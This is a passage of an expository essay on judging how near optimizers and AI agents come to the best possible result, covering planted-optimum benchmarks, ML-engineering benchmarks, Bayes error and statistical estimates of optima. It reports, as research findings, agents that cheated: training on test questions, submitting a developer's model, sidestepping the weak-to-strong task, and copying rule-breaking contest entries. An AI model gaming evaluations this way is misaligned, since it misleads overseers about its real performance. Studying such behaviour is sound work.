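### The same test for quantum circuits

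Seventeen years later, Cong and a student applied the idea to quantum computers. A quantum circuit is a list of operations, called gates, on qubits. On many devices, a two-qubit gate works only if the hardware connects the two qubits directly. A layout program assigns the circuit's qubits to the device's qubits and, where necessary, inserts SWAP gates to bring qubits that share a gate next to each other. The extra gates usually make the circuit deeper, meaning it takes more time steps, which is a problem because qubits keep their state only briefly.

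Tan and Cong (2020), in *Optimality Study of Existing Quantum Computing Layout Synthesis Tools*, noted that researchers had been able to compare these programs only with one another. Their benchmark, QUEKO, starts with a device and a chosen depth T:

1. **Backbone.** Build a chain of T gates, each sharing a qubit with the one before. These gates have to run one after another, so no version of the circuit can take fewer than T steps.
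2. **Sprinkling.** Add gates in unused places within the same T steps, in proportions copied from real circuits.
3. **Scrambling.** Rename the qubits at random, which hides the original layout.

A program that recovers the original layout needs no SWAP gates and achieves depth T. The table shows average depth divided by T for circuits with T up to 45. The circuits for the larger device also had more gates per step.

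| Program | 16-qubit device | 54-qubit device |
|---|---|---|
| tket, from Cambridge Quantum Computing | 1.5 | 1 to 5 |
| Qiskit, from IBM | 5 | 11 to 14 |
| Cirq, from Google | 10 | 35 to 50 |
| Academic program by Zulehner and colleagues | 12 | Ran out of memory |

The table covers the 2020 versions of the programs with default settings, so it doesn't show how current versions perform. The best of the four still took up to five times as many steps as necessary, and comparing it only with the other three would not have shown this.

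### Do planted problems resemble real ones?

Problems built around a known answer can have features that real ones lack. In PEKO's circuits, all modules are the same size and every net connects close neighbors. Chang and colleagues warned that good results on such circuits might not carry over to real ones. Poor results might not carry over either, since designers tune their programs for real circuits, where short nets aren't the only concern.

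The best layout for a QUEKO circuit never needs a SWAP gate. A program can therefore find it by looking for a copy of the circuit's connections within the device's connections, a standard problem called subgraph isomorphism. That method can't fully solve a circuit that needs SWAP gates, so a program could do well on QUEKO without being good at inserting them.

Later benchmarks removed some of these features. *Locality and Utilization in Placement Suboptimality* (Cong, Romesis et al., 2023) describes one set of planted circuits with long-distance nets and another with empty space and modules of very different sizes.

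*Assessing Quantum Layout Synthesis Tools via Known Optimal-SWAP Cost Benchmarks* (Ping, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents quantum circuits whose minimum number of SWAP gates is known. Each circuit is made of sections. In the simplest kind of section, one qubit interacts with all its neighbors on the device and then with one more qubit. No fixed layout gives it enough neighbors for that, so the section needs at least one SWAP gate. The sections have to run one after another, and no single SWAP gate can count for two sections. A circuit with *n* sections therefore needs at least *n* SWAP gates, and the solution built into it uses exactly *n*.

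The best program tested, IBM's LightSABRE, used 63 times as many SWAP gates as necessary, and tket used 330 times as many. So the large gaps in QUEKO weren't just a result of its circuits needing no SWAP gates. But these ratios aren't comparable with QUEKO's, because they count only SWAP gates. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 gates and needs 5 additional SWAP gates, each made of three ordinary gates. A program that uses 63 times as many SWAP gates produces a circuit with 1,945 gates instead of 1,015, or about 1.9 times as many.

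Another way to meet the objection is to find true optima for real circuits small enough to solve exactly. *Depth-Optimal Quantum Layout Synthesis as SAT* (2025) compares layout programs with exact solvers on 220 benchmark circuits. All but one of the tools could solve 129 of the circuits, and every tool could solve 93. Exact solutions avoid artificial structure but cover only problems that can be solved exactly, while planted problems can be as large as the ones an overseer cares about. If an optimizer does badly on both kinds of problem, artificial structure is probably not the reason.

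### Known answers in tests of AI agents

Ren, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A2utoLPBench*, plant optima in linear programs for AI agents. Their generator picks the answer, the resource prices and the constraint coefficients, and then calculates the rest of the problem from these. For example, suppose the answer is x = 3 and y = 2, the prices are 1 and 2, and the constraints limit 2x + y and x + 3y. At the chosen answer, these sums are 8 and 9, which become the limits. Adding the first sum to twice the second gives the objective, so the problem is:

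maximize 4x + 7y, with 2x + y ≤ 8 and x + 3y ≤ 9

The constraints and their multipliers together prove that 4x + 7y can't exceed 8 + 2 × 9 = 26, and the chosen answer gives 26.

A language model then turns the numbers into a word problem, and the agent has to find the optimum to within 1%. The model DeepSeek-V4 solved all of the smallest problems but only 8.3% of those with 40 variables and 40 constraints. This result is weak evidence of how well it searches for good solutions, because a standard solver given only the numbers found the right answer to all 256 published problems. The agent struggled to turn long texts into correct programs. The best answer also uses up every resource exactly, so an agent that noticed this could solve a problem with 40 variables and 40 constraints as a set of 40 equations, without optimizing anything.

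Other benchmarks score agents against reference answers, some with stronger guarantees than others. In *ConstraintBench* (2026), language models solve 200 planning problems directly, and the score includes the gap to a solver-verified answer. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026) has twelve industrial tasks with expert-checked models and known "optimal or near-optimal" solutions. An agent that matches a solution that is only near-optimal may still be able to improve its result.

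The guarantee is weakest in *OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which includes ten classic hard problems such as the travelling salesman. Its "upper bound" is the result of an expert heuristic such as simulated annealing, a form of random search. Li and colleagues distinguish this from the true optimum, but a reader who sees only the label could mistake it for a limit.

Researchers can more easily build a coding problem around a known good solution than around a provably optimal one. Each deliberately slowed program in *PERFOPT-Bench*, for example, has a faster original, but nobody has proved that the original is the fastest possible.

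### Problems without a known limit

Slides on testing algorithms from NISS, a US statistics institute, list comparison with a computable bound as one of six ways to report a result's quality, but note that many problems have no such bound. Some problems may not have an optimum at all, such as the search for elliptic curves of ever higher rank. An elliptic curve is a type of cubic equation, and its rank measures how rich its set of rational solutions is. A new record shows that a curve of that rank exists, but nobody knows whether ranks have a maximum, so the record's distance from the optimum may not be defined.

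## Judging machine-learning engineering, where no physical limit applies

A model's accuracy, unlike the rank of an elliptic curve, has an obvious maximum of 100%. On most tasks even the best possible model falls short of that, and nobody knows by how much. A hardware roofline can't be used to calculate the shortfall, because it only shows how quickly a processor can do a given amount of training. The trained model's accuracy depends on the data, the training method and how predictable the answers are.

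Ratios also mean less here than they do for runtimes. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% multiplies the accuracy by only 1.01 but halves the number of errors.

The scores are noisy as well. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 90% will usually score between 88% and 92%. An agent that tries many variants and keeps the best will tend to overstate its improvement. If 50 variants all had a true accuracy of 90% and their scores varied independently, the best of them would score about 92%, and the agent would report a gain of two points that doesn't exist. Training adds more randomness, since two runs of the same code with different random seeds produce different models. Measuring that variation requires repeating the training run, which can take days, whereas a kernel can be timed again in seconds.

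References also go out of date because the best method keeps changing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public data and published training recipes from 2019 to 2025. They found that newer data made training 12.0 times as compute-efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as compute-efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold, nearly doubling every year. At that rate, a two-year-old expert solution needs about 3.5 times as much computation as a current one to do equally well.

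### Yardsticks made from other people's results

With no physical limit to measure against, most benchmarks compare the agent with people. MLE-bench, which OpenAI researchers published in 2024, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The benchmark checks whether the agent's score would have earned a medal on the human leaderboard. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, a bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10%. The best agent in the original study ran on OpenAI's o1-preview and earned at least a bronze in 16.9% of the competitions. Other agents had more than doubled that figure by the end of 2025.

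A competition medal reflects an agent's rank among the entrants, not how close its result is to the best achievable one. If the top hundred teams score within a tenth of a percentage point of each other, luck can decide who gets gold. Many of the competitions are also years old, so an agent using newer pretrained models can beat every entrant and still be far from what is possible now.

Li and colleagues' OPT-BENCH also uses 20 machine-learning tasks from Kaggle and scores each agent in two ways. The first score is the agent's result divided by the same model's result without memory of its earlier attempts. The second is how much of the gap between the supplied starting solution and a gold-medal solution the agent closed. The table shows three of the 19 models tested, after 20 steps.

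| Model | Improvement ratio | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.15 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 1.89 | 0.61 |
| o3-mini | 1.35 | 0.65 |

The two scores rank these models in opposite orders. A model can get a high ratio by doing badly without its memory, just as a kernel can get a high speedup from a slow baseline. All three models are old, so the figures are useful for comparing the scores but not for judging current agents.

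MLRC-Bench (2025) uses seven machine-learning research competitions and measures how much of the gap between a baseline and the top human entry an AI agent closes. The best agent in the original study closed 9.3% of it. The top human entries showed that much better results were possible. A score of 100% would have been harder to interpret, because the winner may have stopped at the deadline with ideas left to try.

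RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, tested this directly by giving many experts the same tasks. Its seven research-engineering tasks each have a starting solution that scores 0 and a strong reference solution that scores 1. In 71 attempts of eight hours each, experts matched or beat the reference 24% of the time, so 1 was clearly not the maximum score. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, divided among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. Agents have improved greatly since then, but a lead at one time budget still doesn't show who would lead at another.

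PostTrainBench (2026) gives an agent a small language model that has only learned to predict text, and ten hours on one H100 GPU to train it to do well on a test. The reference is the version of the same model that the model's developer trained to follow instructions. In the original results, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' versions.

The developers had far more time and computing power, so the difference doesn't show that the agent used its ten hours badly. The developers' versions also aren't an upper limit, since one agent's model scored 89% on a test of calling software functions, while the developer's version of that model scored 67%. The developer had trained a general assistant, but the agent could concentrate on the test. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by handing in the developer's finished model.

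### TasteVal: how much computing an agent saves

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much computing time an agent needs to match an expert. Its eight unpublished tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning existing models. The agent only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI system, the same one in every run, writes and runs the code. Each run has up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, to work under the same conditions, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline.

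The main metric, the compute multiplier, compares how many hours two runs took to reach the weaker run's final score. If the expert finishes the 40 hours with a score that the agent reached after 20, the agent's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' runs cost $9,123, including their pay. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

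The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly. On a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1, the leading models' scores have doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. Diminishing returns could explain the difference. If each doubling of computing time adds one point, starting from zero after the first hour, an expert has 5.3 points after 40 hours. An agent 2.3 times as efficient has 6.5 points with the same computing time, only 23% more.

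An agent can beat the TasteVal experts and still be far from the optimum, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks whose best achievable scores are far beyond the experts'. The compute multiplier doesn't measure how far a run gets beyond the expert, since it depends only on how soon the run passed the expert's final score. To reduce this problem, the study also compares recent models with Claude Opus 5. Many runs were still improving when their time ran out. After the 30th hour, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs improved their test score, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

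The agents and the experts also mostly searched among known methods. An AI system classified 540 of the agents' submissions by novelty and found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. Most of the experts' submissions also combined published techniques. The expert baseline therefore gives little indication of what a new method could achieve.

The experts handled noise better. The strongest first measured how much identical runs varied, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An overseer can check an agent's records for such repeats before believing a small gain.

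All of this assumes the agent can see its score as it works. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also made versions that hid the scoring method and the validation data. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. Real research often has no agreed score, so agents may do worse at it than the main results suggest.

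### Anthropic's automated researchers and expert hours

In 2026 Anthropic gave agents a research problem, weak-to-strong supervision, whose ceiling was the performance of another trained model. In this problem, a weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one, and the aim is to get the stronger model to outperform the weak one. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

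The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the fraction of the gap between a weak teacher's accuracy and a ceiling that is closed by a strong student model trained on the teacher's labels. The ceiling is the accuracy the same strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75. But 80% is only what one training method achieved with correct labels. If a better method could reach 85%, the student would have recovered 0.60 of the gap to that higher ceiling. A student can also score above 1 if its training method makes better use of imperfect labels than the ceiling model's method makes of correct ones.

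Two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97, just 0.03 below the ceiling of 1.

The result transferred unevenly to other settings. On data the agents hadn't worked with, their best method had a PGR of 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for coding. Anthropic also tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. The agents had developed the method on small open-weight models, and it may have depended on features of those models and their data. Some agents also tried to avoid solving the intended problem. In one mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary.

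Anthropic has also measured agents against hours of expert work. One task in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, is to speed up code that trains a small language model on a CPU. Anthropic equated a fourfold speedup with 4 to 8 hours of an expert's time. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged a 16.5-fold speedup in November 2025. This result shows that the agent can replace at least a day's work, but not how much faster the code could still become. It also doesn't necessarily mean the agent did four times as much work as the threshold represents, since later improvements usually take longer to find than early ones.

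Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still has a section on task-based evaluations, but its summary judgment compares the model with employees instead of hours. It concludes that the model is "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers".

### Estimating the lowest possible error

People's results show what is achievable, but not what is impossible. For that, the overseer needs the Bayes error, which is the error rate that no classifier can avoid with the information it has. Suppose 1,000 people filled in loan applications identically and 700 of them repaid. The best a classifier can do is to predict that all of them will repay, and it will be wrong about 300. In general, if p(x) is the probability that an applicant with form x repays,

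Bayes error = average over all applicants of min(p(x), 1 − p(x))

The Bayes error is a limit only for the given inputs. Adding a question about income to the form could separate some of the people who repay from those who don't, which would lower the limit. The Bayes error is also hard to measure, because in most real data no two inputs are identical and nobody can observe p(x) directly.

When several people label the same examples, their disagreements provide some evidence of the best achievable score. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher agrees with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agrees 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

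The ceiling must be at least 77%, since a model that copied the human researcher would score that. How much higher it is depends on why people disagree with the labels:

| Explanation of the 23% disagreement | Ceiling | Fable 5's progress from 50% to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 46% of the pairs are toss-ups and everyone agrees on the rest | 77% | 37% |
| The labels and the researchers each have a 13.3% chance of error on every pair | 86.7% | 27% |
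| The labels are all right and the researchers are wrong on 23% of the pairs | 100% | 20% |

The second row comes from assuming that the label and the researcher each err independently with probability *e*. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.23 and *e* = 0.133. A model that always gave the right answer would agree with 86.7% of the labels. If people tend to make the same mistakes, a model could score higher by learning to predict them.

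Fable 5's score is also uncertain because it comes from only 92 pairs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so even if the ceiling is exactly 77%, the model could have covered anywhere from 0% to 74% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling.

The ceiling also changes when the labels improve. In one comparison, letting the raters discuss their scores and keeping only confident judgments raised agreement with other researchers from 53% to 68%.

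If each example has only one label, the label of the most similar example can substitute for a second rater's. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that with unlimited data, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest example has at most twice the Bayes error. For two classes, if this classifier's error rate is R, the Bayes error is between (1 − √(1 − 2R))/2 and R. An error rate of 23% gives a range of 13.3% to 23%, the same as in the first two rows of the table. With limited data, even the nearest example may be quite different, so the Bayes error can lie outside this range.

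For language models, researchers often estimate a floor from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's loss (its prediction error) falls as training uses more computation. A common form is

loss = E + A / C^α

where C is the amount of computation and A and α are constants fitted to past runs. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited computation because some text is unpredictable.

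Suppose three training runs, each with 100 times as much computation as the one before, have losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.20. The first increase in computation lowered the loss by 0.50 and the second by 0.30, or 0.6 times as much. Under the formula, each later drop is also 0.6 times the one before it, so all the remaining drops add up to 0.30 × 0.6 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.45. The floor is therefore 2.20 − 0.45 = 1.75.

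| Measured loss of the third run | Estimated floor | Loss still removable |
|---|---|---|
| 2.19 | 1.68 | 0.51 |
| 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.45 |
| 2.21 | 1.81 | 0.40 |

A measurement error of less than half a percent changes the removable loss by more than 10%. All three estimates also assume that the formula stays accurate far beyond the largest run.

Published estimates have the same problem. In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted a formula to the experiments behind their Chinchilla model and estimated an irreducible loss of 1.69. Two years later, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to data they recovered from a chart in the DeepMind paper, and got 1.82. The two formulas predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla itself, 1.94 and 1.97, but the first implies that a further 0.25 could be removed, and the second only 0.16.

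Repeating experiments is a more direct way to measure noise. In another part of TasteVal, models had to predict the scores of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine times each to estimate the unavoidable part of the prediction error. They put this floor at 0.211, while predicting that each score would equal the previous one gave an error of 0.608. The best models had closed half of that gap. The repeats didn't capture variation in how the coding agent carries out the same instructions, so the true floor is probably higher. If it were 0.30, the same models would have closed almost two thirds of the gap.

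### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. To calculate a model's loss on a text, one takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) and averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI developers use this measure to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

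According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reports a loss on its own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss of OpenAI's models would fall from 0.76 to 0.68 in about six months and reach zero within five years. A loss of zero is impossible because nobody can perfectly predict what a programmer will write next. Progress must therefore eventually slow, but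 the data don't show when.

| If the floor is | Share of the gap from GPT-3.5 to the floor closed at 0.76 |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | 68% |
| 0.50 | 47% |
| 0.30 | 33% |

Nobody has published evidence that would settle which of these floors is closest.

A plateau can be mistaken for a floor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anyone fitting a curve in late 2025 could have wrongly concluded that the floor was close to 0.9.

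One explanation for the fast progress is that OpenAI had been using its methods badly. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this view, the progress is partly catching up and could slow again once those ideas run out. This is plausible, though gw relies on public remarks and outside estimates of OpenAI's training schedule.

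The plateau could also be partly an artifact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, an equally good model's loss per token would be about 5% higher. At a loss of 0.91, that is an increase of about 0.045, enough to hide two years of progress at the earlier rate. The test also used only a small amount of text.

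Even knowing the exact lowest achievable loss wouldn't show how capable a model could become. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's losses in reply and pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three, about 0.876, but scores 137. An agent that improves pretraining and one that improves reinforcement learning therefore need separate measures.

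### How far open contests have moved a strong start

In the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest that began in 2024, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The original training program was respectable and took 45 minutes. By the middle of 2025, participants had cut this to under three minutes, more than 15 times as fast. Because the loss is fixed, entries can be compared by runtime, but the hardware's speed still gives no useful lower bound on that runtime, since a better method can reach the same loss with less computation. The rules require statistical evidence that a new record's average loss meets the target, so that a lucky run doesn't count.

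Each record also became a test for agents. The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark (2025) gives an agent the code for one record, and the agent must match the next. The score is the time the agent saves divided by the time the next record saved. If one record takes 10 minutes, the next takes 8 and the agent's version takes 9, the score is 0.5. In the original study, agents struggled to reproduce the improvements even when given detailed descriptions of them. An agent that scored 1 by matching an early record would still have been far from the optimum, since people later beat that record many times.

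OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest fixed the training time and let the model's quality vary. Participants had ten minutes to train a model on eight H100 GPUs, and the model and its training code together had to fit in 16 megabytes. The score was the model's loss in bits per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how the model divides text into tokens. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that over 1,000 people, most of whom used AI coding agents, made more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks.

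The supplied baseline scored 1.22. In a separate track for experimental ideas, half the leaderboard entries beat it, and the best reached 1.12, about 8% lower. On the record track, some of the strongest results came from careful tuning of existing parts, and others from new ways of compressing the weights, dividing the text or reusing layers of the network. One approach kept training the model during the test, using only text it had already scored. A floor estimated from the original type of model wouldn't have allowed for all of these changes.

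The contest score has two floors. The first is set by the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can beat. The second is the best score possible with 16 megabytes and ten minutes of training, and it is probably much higher. A participant deciding whether to continue needs to know the second floor, but a scaling law for large models could at most estimate the first.

Some submissions with unusually good scores broke the rules, and other participants' agents copied their invalid approach and kept developing it. OpenAI sometimes received hundreds of submissions a day, too many to inspect by hand, so it built an AI system to flag suspicious ones for human review. OpenAI also independently reproduced every result on the record leaderboard.

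## Estimating the optimum from the searches themselves

Participants in Parameter Golf couldn't calculate the best possible score under the contest's rules, but they could see other submissions' scores. Overseers are often in the same position. They have no proof, useful physical limit or expert to rely on, only the results of one or more searches.

A search that finds a faster program proves that the old one had at least that much room for improvement, but a search that finds nothing faster is only weak evidence that the old one is optimal, because it may have missed an improvement. If an improvement exists and each run of an agent has a 5% chance of finding it, ten runs will all miss it 60% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

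Albrecht and colleagues tested a scheduling agent that reached the proven limit in one of 34 attempts on each of two problems, and in none of 58 attempts on a third. If the third problem were as hard as the other two, the agent would still fail all 58 attempts about 18% of the time. An agent that never considers the right method has no chance of success, so even a thousand failures would not show how good that method is.

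### Estimating the lowest value from a sample

Researchers have tried since the 1970s to learn more from repeated searches. McRoberts (1971), in *A Search Model for Evaluating Combinatorially Explosive Problems*, fitted a statistical distribution to search results, estimated the optimum from it, and used the estimate to decide whether to continue. Golden and Alt (1979), in *Interval estimation of a global optimum for large combinatorial problems*, developed a way to calculate an interval that should contain the optimum. The reasoning has four steps:

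1. Suppose each solution a search examines has a small chance of being within a distance *x* of the optimum, and that this chance is about *k*·*x*^*c* when *x* is small.
2. A search that examines *m* solutions ends more than *x* above the optimum only if all *m* miss. The chance of that is (1 − *k*·*x*^*c*)^*m*, or about exp(−*m*·*k*·*x*^*c*).
3. Choose *b* so that *m*·*k*·*b*^*c* = 1. The chance of ending more than *x* above the optimum is then exp(−(*x*/*b*)^*c*). This is a Weibull distribution whose lower end is the optimum. Its scale *b* measures how spread out the results are, and *c* sets its shape.
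4. Putting *x* = *b* gives a chance of e^−1, or 37%, whatever the shape. The chance that *n* independent searches all end more than *b* above the optimum is therefore e^−*n*.

The optimum can't be worse than the best result, so:

probability that (best result − *b*) ≤ optimum ≤ best result = 1 − e^−*n*

Suppose ten independent searches for a faster kernel end at these runtimes, in milliseconds:

10.0, 10.6, 10.9, 11.2, 11.5, 11.7, 12.0, 12.5, 13.1, 14.2

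The overseer doesn't know *b* and has to estimate it from the same ten numbers. Rardin and Uzsoy (2001), in *Experimental Evaluation of Heuristic Optimization Algorithms*, give a simple formula for the lower end that uses only the best, second-best and worst results:

(10.0 × 14.2 − 10.6²) / (10.0 + 14.2 − 2 × 10.6) = 29.64 / 3.0 = 9.88

About 63% of results should lie within *b* of the optimum, so the seventh of the ten should be about *b* above it. That gives *b* = 12.0 − 9.88 = 2.12, and the interval runs from 7.88 to 10.0 milliseconds. If the interval contains the optimum, the best kernel takes at most 27% longer than the optimum.

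The formula gives a confidence of 1 − e^−10, or 99.995%. The real confidence is much lower, because *b* is an uncertain estimate from ten numbers. More searches would raise the stated confidence but wouldn't narrow the interval, whose width is always *b*.

Los and Lardinois (1982) proposed a version that does narrow with more searches, but Akyüz, Öncan and Altınel (2009) explain in *The Multi-commodity Capacitated Multi-facility Weber Problem* that it depends on the shape *c*. At 95% confidence, the interval for the ten runtimes would start at 9.36 if *c* is 1 and at 8.58 if *c* is 3. A standard formula estimates *c* as 1.67 here, which gives a starting point of 8.97, but ten results are too few to estimate *c* well.

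De Haan (1981) used only the two best results. He considered points chosen uniformly at random and a function with a single lowest point, according to a review of *Estimation of the extreme value and the extreme points*. Let the best result be a distance *d*₁ above the minimum and the second best a distance *d*₂. For a large sample, (*d*₁/*d*₂)^*c* is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so it is below 0.95 in 95% of samples. Solving for the minimum gives an interval that extends below the best result by

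(second best − best) / (0.95^(−1/*c*) − 1)

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) notes that the shape is often taken to be half the number of variables. With four variables, the interval is about 38 times as wide as the gap between the two best results. For the ten runtimes, the interval would be 23 milliseconds wide, which is useless for a kernel that takes 10 milliseconds. If an overseer could time thousands of random settings and the two best differed by 0.01 milliseconds, the interval would be 0.4 milliseconds wide.

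### How the intervals have performed

Akyüz and colleagues tested Golden and Alt's interval on 30 invented problems of placing facilities to minimize transport costs. The intervals were 22% to 35% wide on average, depending on the search method and sampling. All but one of the intervals that passed the statistical checks contained the cost of the best solution from 40,000 runs.

However, that solution came from the same two search methods, and nobody had proved it optimal. The lower ends of the intervals were on average only 0.8% to 6.2% away from it, so if the true optima were a few percent lower, many of the intervals would have missed them.

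Carling and Meng (2015), in *Confidence in heuristic solutions?*, ran a better test, using 40 facility-location problems with known optima. They found statistical bounds reliable, and much more efficient than proven ones, as long as the sampled solutions were close to the optimum. But an overseer who doesn't know the optimum can't check that condition.

Rardin and Uzsoy estimated the optimum for 240 problems of scheduling jobs on one machine, using the results of a local search that restarted from random schedules. Many estimates were very close to the best known schedule's score, but many others had to be wrong because they were worse than the best score that the study's five methods had found. Rardin and Uzsoy suspect that ties partly caused these errors, since many schedules had exactly the same score and the estimation method assumes a continuous range of scores.

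Their comparison of search methods suggests another reason. On one group of 80-job problems, local search with restarts produced schedules averaging 118.7% worse than the best known, the same as without restarts. The best version of tabu search, which can accept a worse schedule and temporarily forbids undoing recent moves, matched the best known schedule on every problem in the group. No formula applied to the local search's results alone could reliably have shown how much better tabu search would do.

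### Why the method fails for agents

Agents break two of the method's assumptions. The first is that runs are independent. Ten runs of the same model share the same training and often produce similar ideas, even if they can't see each other's work. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had coding agents improve the programs that control other AI agents. The coding agents could change tools and program structure, but they mostly rewrote prompts, and their changes varied little.

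If ten runs explore only two different ideas, they may provide little more information than two independent searches. With *n* = 2, the formula gives a confidence of 86%, instead of the 99.995% it gives with *n* = 10. *Statistical Inference with Large Combinatorial Problems* recommends deleting repeated solutions before fitting the distribution. This removes exact duplicates, but ten agents can still write kernels that use the same algorithm and count as different solutions because their code and runtimes differ.

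The other assumption is that the searches could find the optimum, because the lower end of the fitted distribution is only the best result this kind of search can reach. If the ten kernels above all use one algorithm and a different algorithm takes 3 milliseconds, the interval from 7.88 to 10.0 is wrong, and a hundred more runs of the same kind would only make it look more certain. On Hume's task, a distribution fitted to the plateau near 2,160 cycles would have put the optimum just below that plateau, at more than twice the best cycle count now known.

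Shu (2026), in *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems*, separates the two sources of error:

result − optimum = (result − best reachable) + (best reachable − optimum)

Running the same search for longer can reduce only the first part. The second requires different methods, tools or starting points.

Shu measured both parts on 270 artificial problems, each with 101 possible solutions and a known optimum. Each search had 45 tries. Local search reached the region around the optimum in 21% of runs and ended 3.19 units above the optimum on average. Random sampling within the area where local search started did about as badly, so the poor results came from the area rather than the search method. Random sampling of all 101 solutions reached the right region in 99% of runs and ended 0.15 units above the optimum.

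This doesn't make random sampling a good substitute for an agent. Forty-five random tries have about a 36% chance of finding the best of 101 solutions, but only a 0.0045% chance of finding the best of a million. There are vastly more than a million possible kernels.

### Extrapolating a progress curve

An overseer can also plot the best result so far against the number of attempts and estimate where the curve is heading. Under the Weibull model, the typical distance between the best of *n* searches and the lower end shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/*c*). The curve therefore has the form

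best after *n* attempts = lower end + *B* / *n*^(1/*c*)

where *B* is a constant fitted to the data. This is the same form as the scaling law for a model's loss, and the estimated floor is similarly sensitive to small errors. With *c* = 1.67, halving the remaining distance takes about 3.2 times as many attempts, and with *c* = 3 it takes eight times as many.

Suppose the best runtime is 20 milliseconds after 10 attempts, 14 after 100 and 11 after 1,000. The fitted curve levels off at 8 milliseconds. If the last runtime were 11.5 instead of 11, it would level off at 9.7, while the prediction for 10,000 attempts would change less, from 9.5 to 10.5. Curves are therefore better for predicting the gain from somewhat more searching than for estimating the optimum. The overseer can test such a prediction by fitting the curve to the first half of the attempts and comparing what it predicts with the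 results of the second half.

A long stretch without improvement is weaker evidence that a search is near the optimum than it looks. If an agent's attempts were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the best of 100 would be equally likely to come at any point in the sequence. There would be a 40% chance that it came in the first 40 attempts and was followed by at least 60 without progress. Another 100 attempts would still have a 50% chance of producing a new best, though the gain might be small.

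The curve also assumes that the agent keeps searching in the same way. On one problem, Albrecht and colleagues' scheduling agent made almost all its progress after changing its approach, and nothing in the earlier part of the curve predicted this.

### Bringing in different searchers

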